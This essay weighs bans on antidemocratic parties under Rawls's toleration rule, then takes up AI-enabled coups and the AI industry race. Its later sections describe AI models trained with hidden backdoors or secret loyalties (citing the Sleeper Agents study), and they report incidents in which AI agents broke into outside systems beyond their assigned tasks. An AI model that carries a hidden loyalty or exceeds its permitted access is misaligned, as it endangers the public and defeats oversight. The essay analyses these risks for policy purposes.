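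Tim Bale (2007) examined Turkey, Spain and Belgium in "Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?" and found that the consequences were generally less dire than critics predict. Spain is probably the best case for bans. Its Supreme Court outlawed Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque armed group ETA, in 2003, and ETA gave up its armed campaign in 2011. A successor party that rejects violence has been legal since 2012. Arrests had also weakened ETA, so the ban may deserve only part of the credit. Still, Batasuna's leaders knew what they had to give up to return to politics, while Turkey's Kurdish parties had no such assurance. Turkey's Constitutional Court has dissolved one Kurdish party after another since 1993. Supporters have founded a new one each time, and the party they had in June 2015 won 13% of the vote.

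Milder legal action can also backfire. Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese found that support for the Dutch politician Geert Wilders's party rose after a court ordered his prosecution for hate speech in 2009. That case was against one man, but a party facing a ban can also gain sympathy votes while it awaits judgment, though not after it is dissolved.

Silencing Hitler might have achieved little. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) compared election results in places where he spoke between 1927 and 1933 with results in similar places where he did not. They found that his speeches made almost no difference, except perhaps in the short presidential run-off campaign of 1932. This finding can't be extended to dissolving his party, which also recruited members, raised money and ran a private army. But it suggests that anyone who wants to stop such a movement should worry more about its organisation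 than about its leader's speeches.

### Who decides who is an enemy

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman object to militant democracy on principle in "What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?" (2017). They argue that democratic procedures can settle disputes among the members of a political community but not who the members are, because people would first have to agree on who may take part in that decision. So when a state excludes some citizens as enemies of democracy, it makes an ultimately arbitrary choice that no democratic procedure can justify. They also argue that those in power can use this exclusion against an ever wider range of opponents.

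Part of this objection is too strong. Every democracy has to decide who may vote, for instance by setting a minimum age, and if it put that question to a vote, people could also dispute who should take part in that vote. If this made the decision arbitrary, all elections would be arbitrary too. Banning a party still requires judgment, but a published definition, a hearing and a requirement that six of eight judges agree leave much less room for arbitrary decisions than Päts had in Estonia.

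The prediction that party bans will spread to more targets has a mixed record. West Germany banned a neo-Nazi party and, four years later, the Communist Party, and it prosecuted thousands of people. Turkey has dissolved more than twenty parties since the 1960s, including Kurdish, Islamist and Communist ones. But Germany's constitutional court has banned no party since 1956, and in 2017 it narrowed its own power to do so. The difference is presumably due more to the independence of the courts and the strength of the opposition than to the wording of the law. If so, the power to ban parties is safest in countries with independent courts and a strong opposition, which are also the least likely to need it.

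Alexander Kirshner defends a limited version in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). Rawls thinks the intolerant have no right to complain, but Kirshner holds that even antidemocrats have a claim to take part in politics. They pay taxes and obey laws like everyone else, and most want ordinary things from government, such as a hospital or a bus route. He argues that a democracy wrongs them if it excludes them merely for their beliefs, and that even a justified exclusion does some moral harm. He would therefore permit intervention only to stop people from violating other citizens' right to participate. Those who intervene should do no more than this requires, and they remain responsible for the harm they cause and for bringing the excluded back into politics.

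On Kirshner's view, the state could act against a party whose stewards beat up voters at polling stations, but would have to readmit it when the beatings stopped. The Spanish ban comes fairly close to this model, while Germany's rule departs from it by keeping a dissolved party and any substitute for it illegal without a time limit. Kirshner's approach also weakens the charge of arbitrariness, because officials have to point to something the party has done to other people. The approach is weak against a party that behaves impeccably until it wins an election. Kirshner could answer that such a party should face argument, opposing coalitions and strong courts until it begins to interfere with other people's rights, but by then it may have the power to appoint the police chief.

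### When to act

The larger a party is, the more harm it can do and the more harm banning it would do. About 560,000 people voted for the NPD in 2013, and more than ten million voted for the AfD in 2025. Dissolving the NPD would have done democracy little harm and almost no good. Dissolving the AfD could prevent much more harm, but it would outlaw the party that about one in six adult citizens chose, and some of them would conclude that their opponents had simply eliminated a competitor.

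There may never have been a time when the AfD was strong enough to be dangerous but still small enough to ban without great harm. In 2013, when it won 4.7%, it was mainly a party of people who disliked the euro. It radicalised as it grew, so the evidence about its aims emerged as it gained voters. A large party also contains more kinds of people than a small one, which makes it harder to prove what the whole party wants. The Cologne judges faced this difficulty, but the court that ruled on the NPD in 2017 could avoid it because that party was small and fairly uniform.

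The length of court proceedings makes the timing even harder. The Constitutional Court took eleven months to ban the Socialist Reich Party, just over three years to refuse to ban the NPD, and almost five years to ban the Communist Party. If the AfD's opponents applied for a ban in early 2027 and the case took as long as the NPD's, the judgment would come in early 2030, after the 2029 national election that the party hopes to win. If the application failed, the AfD could campaign as a party that the country's highest court had cleared.

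These difficulties strengthen the case for safeguards that do not require the state to decide who its enemies are. In December 2024 the Bundestag and the Bundesrat adopted an amendment that applies equally to all parties and restricts no one's speech. It wrote the Constitutional Court's size, its judges' twelve-year terms and the binding force of its rulings into the Basic Law, so that a simple majority could no longer pack the court or ignore it.

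Even this kind of protection has to be adopted while its supporters still hold two-thirds of each chamber, the majority needed to amend the Basic Law. In the 2025 Bundestag election, about 14% of votes went to parties that won no seats under the 5% threshold, so the AfD got 24% of the seats with 20.8% of the vote. If the same share of votes went to such parties again, 29% of the vote would give the AfD just over a third of the seats, and it could block any further amendment by itself.

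## A group that uses AI to seize power

The AfD needs millions of votes to govern Germany, and a party that took power by force would still need soldiers, clerks and engineers to obey it. Advanced AI might let a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, an army or a government, rule without the votes or these people's obedience. This danger fits Rawls's toleration rule more closely than the others people expect from AI, because the group means to take political liberty away from everyone else.

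### Why seizing power takes so many people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trams and cut off the city's water and gas. Kapp gave up after four days because too few people were willing to run the capital for him.

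Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. A president or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A general strike would then achieve little, because machines would run the ministries and waterworks.

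The people who build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve them at a critical moment. An army might buy drones that pass every test and obey its officers for years, then surround parliament when the manufacturer's chief executive wants them to. There is some evidence that tests could miss such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training a model to detect the right moment for a coup is much more complicated, and *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the more difficult attacks it covers. But it also notes that senior executives can often override security controls and justify unusual access, so a company's own rules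 may restrain them less than anyone else there.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning or persuading. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how a small lead could become decisive. The top AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months could bring much more progress. If research ran twenty times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

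Autocrats have a particular reason to want such systems, which Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay about an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier. Dictators depend on police, censors and generals whom they cannot trust. The most capable general is the one best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. AI could watch these subordinates, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending, or replace them. Gunitsky doubts that this will end the dictator's worries. He begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem about a robot king who kills his ministers and family and extends his own body through the capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but whose dreams then conspire against him. A real ruler who replaced his generals with AI would have to trust the AI and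 whoever trained it.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

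The author acknowledges that these figures come from gut estimates and a simple model fed with more gut estimates, so the difference between 23% and 10% means little. The ranking is more useful because, if it is even roughly right, safeguards that rely on governments to police companies do not address the larger part of the danger.

### Intolerant whatever it professes

Rawls's imagined sect is intolerant because of what it teaches, but a group that plans to seize power may teach nothing or have generous ideals. For example, twelve executives and officials might believe in free speech and religious liberty but fear that a hostile country will build superintelligence first. They might plan to take over the government, cancel elections until the danger has passed, and then restore them.

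The twelve are still intolerant in Rawls's sense, because equal political liberty includes an equal say in who governs and in when an emergency is over, and they would keep both decisions for themselves. They may be right about the hostile country, but that gives them no more authority to impose their view of national security than the sect has to impose its view of God's will.

This argument assumes that citizens already have political liberty. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship, and a year later the country held a free election. The officers deprived nobody of a meaningful vote, so it would be unreasonable to count them as intolerant for seizing power.

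In one respect it is easier to show that the twelve are intolerant than that a party is. German judges have to work out what a party with tens of thousands of members really wants, whereas a plan to cancel everyone's vote is itself a denial of equal liberty. But evidence of the plan may be much harder to find, since plotters don't publish their aims as parties do.

Rawls expected free institutions to win people over, but a sect can grow too fast for this to work. A group with AI could escape the process more completely because, unlike a sect, it could grow without recruiting people. The twelve could go from a thousand AI workers to a million in a year by getting more computing power. They also wouldn't need the clerks and tram drivers whose refusal to cooperate defeated Kapp. So people would have less time to come to value the constitution, and the attachment of those who already value it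 would count for less.

### Attempt, preparation and capacity

A general who orders autonomous drones to surround parliament has already attempted to seize power, and ordinary criminal law covers that. But if he succeeds, there may be no court left to try him, so the law also has to apply to people who are still preparing to seize power.

Free societies often act against plotters before they attack. In December 2022 German police arrested 25 people on suspicion of belonging to or supporting a group that planned to storm the Bundestag and put a prince in charge. In America, Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, received an 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but President Trump commuted it in January 2025. A president could do the same for people who had conspired on his own behalf, so criminal law is weakest against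 a head of government, the kind of plotter who worries nonplus most.

Preparing a coup with AI could also look like ordinary work. An engineer who adds examples to a model's training data so that it will later obey the chief executive, even against the law, is working on a computer he is allowed to use. *AI Integrity* predicts that American prosecutors will rely in some cases on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, but notes that nobody has tested whether it applies to authorised employees who subvert a model. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives reason to doubt that it does. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

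Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to give an AI system a secret loyalty. Freedom of speech and conscience don't give anyone the right to sell drones to the army while hiding that the drones obey someone else.

The hard case is a group that could seize power but does not intend to. A developer that is far enough ahead may be able to defeat the state, and a government that controls such a developer may be able to overpower its citizens. Cotra imagines two scenarios, neither of which requires a company to be plotting anything. In one, police and soldiers can protect the country from AI only by using one company's AI. In the other, a company keeps its best system to itself and quickly develops weapons that threaten the American military.

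The toleration rule does not apply to people who have no wish to deny anyone's liberty, and it would be unfair to assume that people want to do so just because they could. Every army chief has some ability to stage a coup, and free societies have long limited that ability without accusing anyone, through rules that apply whoever commands the troops. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time.

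Rawls gives a reason to treat other concentrations of power in the same way. In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice*, he writes that political power "rapidly accumulates and becomes unequal" and that those who gain the advantage can often use the state to keep it. He would therefore keep property widely distributed and have taxpayers fund political parties, even if no rich person were plotting against the constitution. He also accepts limits on majority rule, such as a second chamber and the separation of powers, if they apply to everyone equally. One could defend a limit on exclusive control of very powerful AI on the same grounds, as long as it applied to ministries as well as companies.

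### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other bodies so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three firms supply an army's drones, a plotter who corrupts one firm still doesn't control the drones supplied by the other two.

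Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but she thinks a tighter race would leave them less slack to prevent another danger, AI systems escaping human control. She is more interested in two other rules. One would require companies to sell any model that they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise. Both rules would need a third party to check compliance.

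Requiring companies to sell their internal models to anyone would end exclusive access, but the buyers could include criminals and hostile states. The requirement would therefore need exceptions for the most dangerous abilities, and each exception would restore some exclusivity. Training models to obey the law works better against a company than against a government that controls the legislature. In Germany in late 1933, a model that followed whatever counted as law would have enforced the decrees of Hitler's cabinet. It would need a rule about orders that destroy the constitution, and people would have to decide who interprets that rule.

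Contracts can limit what governments do with AI, though these limits may not be very secure. Dean Ball, a former official in the Trump administration, told Mounk about a Pentagon contract that restricted the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. The Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions, but they have since come into dispute. Such terms protect citizens only while the company is willing to lose the government's business and the government cannot easily find another supplier.

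The six questions have different answers for an arrest and for an audit. An arrest takes freedom of the person, a basic liberty, from named individuals, so the evidence has to show that those individuals had a plan and were acting on it. A court can examine messages, altered training data or orders to drones. The police need not wait until the coup is imminent, because a conspiracy is conduct that more discussion is unlikely to stop. But a writer who argues that a council of engineers should replace parliament is practising subversive advocacy, which Rawls's constitutional-crisis test protects. If the police have only a suspicion, the suspect's employer can take the milder step of withdrawing his access to the model.

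An audit for secret loyalties takes no basic liberty from anyone, though the company has to spend money and give up some secrecy. It can apply to every leading developer, so nobody has to be accused. To justify it, a government therefore needs to show only that people can plant hidden behaviour in an AI and that ordinary tests can miss it. Auditors have to start before the danger is near, because a hidden loyalty is useless to a plotter once someone has found it. Voluntary audits would be less restrictive, but a plotting executive would refuse one or arrange a lenient one. The audits protect equal political liberty and can continue for as long as the capacity to seize power this way exists. The main risk is that a government uses the auditors' access to plant a loyalty of its own, which is a reason to make the auditors answer to more than one branch of government.

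### Without a plot

Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that superintelligence would by strong default end liberal democracy, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, and this rough balance helps prevent coups and permanent dictatorships. Superintelligence could end that balance by letting its controllers defeat everyone else. People would then keep their civil liberties only if the controllers allowed it.

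Suppose a defence agency in a democracy builds the first superintelligence. If its director ignored the elected government, the legislature would have no soldiers to send, and the superintelligence could defeat any the president sent. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that a slave with a kindly master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, citizens would lose their freedom once the director was able to ignore their government, even if she never did.

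Critics can question whether anyone would gain so large an advantage, and whether it would be enough to govern. Several companies and countries are developing AI at once, and the leaders are still close together. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan for twenty years, yet the government it supported fell within weeks as American troops left. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. He is writing about rogue AI, and human plotters may have advantages that a rogue system lacks, such as legal command of an army. Still, they too would have to use software to gain physical control of streets and barracks, and armies usually take years to adopt new equipment.

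In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a broader case for confidence, arguing that democratically governed market economies are the best way to navigate even the far future. They also argue that writers who predict permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutional dynamics that have kept similar predictions about liberal societies from coming true.

The past record's value as evidence depends on why those societies survived. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. If so, the record is weak evidence about a time when AI does most of the work. Afghanistan is weak evidence too, because its government fell when its soldiers stopped fighting for it, and machines might not stop. The word "only" is too strong, since most states look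 after pensioners whose labour they no longer need. But pensioners can vote, and their votes count partly because soldiers and officials accept the results.

Slow adoption makes a sudden seizure of power less likely, because other people have time to notice it and build defences, but it does less to refute Dickens's conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence step by step without any coordinated attempt to take it. Companies replace workers with AI, grow richer, and use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Hadshar, in an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Elections might continue but matter less and less. She doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries at human speed will still work with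 vast AI workforces.

"By strong default" seems to claim too much, because the outcome depends on how fast AI improves and how widely people share it, and neither is settled. A forecast this uncertain could not justify arresting anyone under Rawls's standard of evidence. It is a much better argument for dividing control of AI in advance, which restricts no basic liberty and would help even if Dickens is only partly right.

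Dickens would much prefer that governments pause frontier AI development, but he sketches one way to divide power if they do not. Everyone would first get a personal AI assistant well short of superintelligence. Developers would then improve AI in steps small enough that the newest version could never defeat all the previous ones combined, and would give each version to everyone before starting on the next. A developer that kept a new version to itself would risk a conflict it could not win against the rest of the world.

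He gives gradual sharing of AI perhaps a 1–10% chance of keeping power balanced and warns that wide access could help terrorists if attack turns out to be easier than defence. Gradual sharing would also need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow, with monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a country's data centres if it broke the rules. A pause would need much the same agreement and enforcement, so he doubts that gradual sharing would be any easier.

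## Companies racing to build more capable AI

A group that plots to seize power with AI intends to take away other people's votes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, say they want AI to strengthen democracy. But they are racing each other and several rivals to build systems that their own leaders say could endanger everyone alive.

### Are the companies intolerant?

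The philosopher Émile Torres accuses AI companies of "a form of tyranny" in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026). The companies never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots, let alone superintelligence, although they predict that AI will take people's jobs and might kill everyone. Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest him, and Torres thinks a sane society would likewise shut down the AI companies and put their chief executives on trial.

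This charge mixes claims about what the companies' leaders believe, the risk they impose and the power they stand to gain. People are intolerant in Rawls's sense if they do not accept equal liberty for others, so the leaders' beliefs are the natural place to start.

The leaders of these companies profess broadly liberal values. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promises "a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights" if Western companies build superintelligence in the right way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that "we have to work within the democratic process". Torres does not believe them. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but it never did.

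In Torres's view, the leaders really believe that digital "posthumans" should succeed humanity and colonise space. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species.

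Even if Torres is right about the creed, holding it does not make anyone intolerant. Someone can hope that machines will inherit the galaxy and still accept that living people are entitled to vote against it, just as a Christian can hope for the Last Judgment without wanting to bring it about by force. The broken promise shows that OpenAI's leaders preferred to keep control of their company, as most company leaders do.

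The complaint about risk is stronger, but it describes a different wrong. A driver who takes a petrol tanker through a town without a permit endangers people who never agreed to it, yet he does not dispute their right to vote or worship. Residents also cannot each have a veto over every risk, since one of them could then stop the town from getting petrol. In a democracy, people mostly accept or refuse such risks through their laws. Torres cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. This suggests that many voters would support some control, though not necessarily an end to the whole enterprise. If their representatives passed a law against training such systems and a company secretly continued, "tyranny" would be a much more accurate word for its conduct.

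The companies' growing power could affect free institutions even if nobody intends it to. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that as hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on a few firms' models, those firms take on roles that once belonged to public institutions. If a ministry uses a model to assess benefit claims, for example, a change the developer makes to cut costs may alter who receives benefits. Fortunato adds that large technology firms and populist movements both tend to see courts and regulators as obstacles, though for different reasons. But a company can dislike regulators and still accept equal liberty, and it can acquire this kind of power without hostility to anyone. The growth of such power is a reason to limit private power in general, as Rawls wanted to limit concentrated property,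 without accusing its holders.

The companies also have an argument for racing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He argues that a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He points to steps that cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons to its models.

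The critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the company needed flexibility in its commitments, but he agreed that it could have handled the comment better.

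Amodei's argument works only if rivals would race about as hard without Anthropic, and if Anthropic's example improves their conduct more than its competition speeds them up. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and every company can think of itself as the careful one. But if the argument is sound, it supports a rule that binds every company in the race, because a careful company would then no longer have to keep up with careless ones.

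Amodei seems to accept this. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. People who ask a government to help restrain their own industry do not look much like Rawls's sect. On present evidence the companies are not intolerant, so the toleration rule gives no ground for restraining them.

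### Is a basic liberty at stake?

This helps the companies less than it may seem, because Rawls's strict standards protect only the basic liberties. In his 1981 lecture, Rawls denies that "liberty as such" has any priority. He recognises a general presumption against legal restrictions without sufficient reason, but public safety can be a sufficient reason. He keeps the list of basic liberties short because adding to it could weaken protection of the most essential ones.

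Rawls includes a right to personal property in his list of basic liberties but deliberately leaves out a right to own means of production. He asks what people need to develop two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. People need some property of their own for independence and self-respect, but they don't need a data centre for either, and training a frontier model in one is industrial production.

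The same passage also counts against Torres. Rawls leaves the opposite right off his list of basic liberties too, an equal right to take part in controlling means of production that society owns. So the public has no basic liberty to a say in how companies design their models. Because the list leaves both questions open, legislators may decide to give the public that say or to let companies choose their own designs.

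A legislature may therefore license, inspect or limit the training of large models by ordinary law. It may weigh the probability and size of the harm against the burden of the rule, as Learned Hand did in the barge case. It does not have to show that the companies are intolerant, that free institutions are in danger, or that there is a constitutional crisis.

A defender of the companies can make a serious case that a ban on training would restrict basic liberties. Rawls lists freedom of association among them, and later in the lecture he says that denying free choice of occupation violates the liberty of the person, as slavery and serfdom do. Forty researchers might leave other jobs to work together because they believe that building superintelligence is the most important thing anyone could do. A ban would end their profession and defeat the purpose of their association. If Torres is right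 about their creed, it may even be their religion. They also develop their ideas by building, so a law that stops their experiments limits what they can find out.

But freedom of occupation protects people from being assigned to a job, or shut out of one because of who they are, and does not entitle them to practise a trade however they like. A ban on making nerve gas does not take away a chemist's freedom of occupation, nor does a licensing law take away a surgeon's. Freedom of association lets the forty meet, recruit and campaign against the ban, but an act that is illegal for one person is still illegal when forty people do it together. Similarly, liberty of conscience does not give members of a religion a right to endanger their neighbours.

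The defender is right about some possible laws. Rawls distinguishes regulating a basic liberty from restricting it, and allows regulation that leaves the liberty's "central range of application" intact. A rule that applies only to training runs needing a large data centre easily meets that condition. But a law forbidding researchers to publish a mathematical argument about training would restrict the content of speech, and a law barring people who believe in posthumans from working in AI would punish them for their beliefs. To pass either law, a government would need the kind of justification Rawls demands for restricting a basic liberty.

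In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), John Tomasi argues that Rawls's list of basic liberties should include owning productive property, because running a business can be as central to a person's life as practising a religion. This is quite persuasive for a woman who has spent years building up a pet-grooming shop, but much less so for a company with thousands of employees and outside investors. Tomasi does not think economic liberties are absolute, even for the shopkeeper.

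### What AI has already done

A law on training needs only a sufficient reason. Anyone who wants to go further, for instance by jailing executives as Torres suggests, has to show the danger in a way that meets the public-evidence requirement. Harm is easiest to show when it has already happened.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

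Anthropic's models have done similar things during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

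In four other incidents, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in which they had wrongly been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration by the people running the tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is mildly reassuring, though most of those transcripts came from settings where a model had little opportunity to do such harm.

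Grossman thinks the worst problems come from people who trust AI too much (*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, 2026). His main example is the American military's reliance on AI to choose targets in Iran, which he blames for the bombing of an elementary school that killed over 100 children. He also cites chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves, and a lawsuit alleging that an insurer used an error-prone model to deny claims. He complains that apocalyptic predictions distract from such harms and suit anyone who opposes the "proven methods" societies already have for dealing with disruptive technology.

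These incidents are a good reason for ordinary rules. The Australian case supports a duty to report break-ins promptly, and the British one supports keeping dangerous tests off the open internet. A legislator can accept both proposals without an opinion about superintelligence. But none of the incidents came close to disabling a parliament or a court, so they do not show that free institutions are in danger.

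Grossman's complaint about distraction is weaker. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), philosophers found no evidence that talk of extinction causes the rise in AI investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made more people worry. Even if warnings about extinction are convenient for somebody, they could still be true.

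### Forecasts and speculation

Expert forecasts are more alarming than anything that has happened so far. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* experiment and heads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. That month Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

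These people know the technology well, and several have a financial reason to play down its dangers, so their warnings deserve weight, though talk of enormous power can also attract investors. But a 10% estimate is a judgment, and other citizens cannot check the reasoning behind it as they could check a membership list. Other experts also disagree. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, a computing prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he recalls that he and Hinton signed a 2023 declaration on the risk of extinction, which LeCun publicly opposed. Bengio saw the disagreement as a sign of "great uncertainty" and a reason for more research.

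People can also exaggerate the forecasts when they repeat them. Torres writes that Amodei sees a 25% chance that AI might kill everyone. But in September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Using such remarks as evidence in a prosecution, as Torres proposes, would also discourage other executives from voicing their worries.

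Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to mid-July, gives a fuller argument that the company's models are safe for now. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and says that severe hidden misalignment, meaning that a model has harmful aims its developer has missed, is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

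METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

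The best outside review found no present catastrophe, but Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove the review's main reason for reassurance. That is a strong argument for checking the next model before anyone relies on it, but it falls well short of showing that a disaster is "reasonably certain or imminent", the standard Rawls sets for limiting liberty of conscience.

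Some of the relevant evidence is also secret. When METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For example, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public risk report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that it was plausible the company had passed that factor.

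The secrecy makes the public-evidence requirement harder to meet, because citizens cannot accept evidence they are not allowed to see. A company should not be able to defeat a safety law by withholding the facts that would support it. Legislators can require the company to show the evidence to independent inspectors and to publish the parts that would not help rivals or criminals, and this would take no basic liberty from anyone.

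The full story of extinction is more speculative than these forecasts. In the version Swoboda and colleagues set out, people fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI, and it seeks resources and resists shutdown because both help with almost any goal. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, who can then no longer correct it. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the self-improvement step as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s without engaging with the technical details. Grossman compares the confidence of people who believe the whole story to religious devotion.

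Despite that comparison, the story is closer to Rousseau's prediction about religious neighbours than to Aquinas's doctrine of the soul. People can test parts of it, for example by measuring whether AI speeds up AI research or whether a model resists shutdown. This matters under Rawls's rule, which excludes arguments that rest on dogma. The story is the right kind of argument for public debate, but nobody has yet established all of its steps.

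A forecast too weak to justify jailing an executive may still justify requiring a licence. Even if the chance of extinction over a decade were one in ten thousand, about a thousandth of Hubinger's estimate, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800,000 lives. Legislators who think licensing would remove a fair part of that risk do not have to decide whether Hubinger or Grossman is closer to the truth.

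### Does the pace of progress change the answer?

Rawls doubted that a free society could rely on patience with a sect that grew too fast to become loyal to the constitution. METR has measured some of the growth in AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

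According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but also that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

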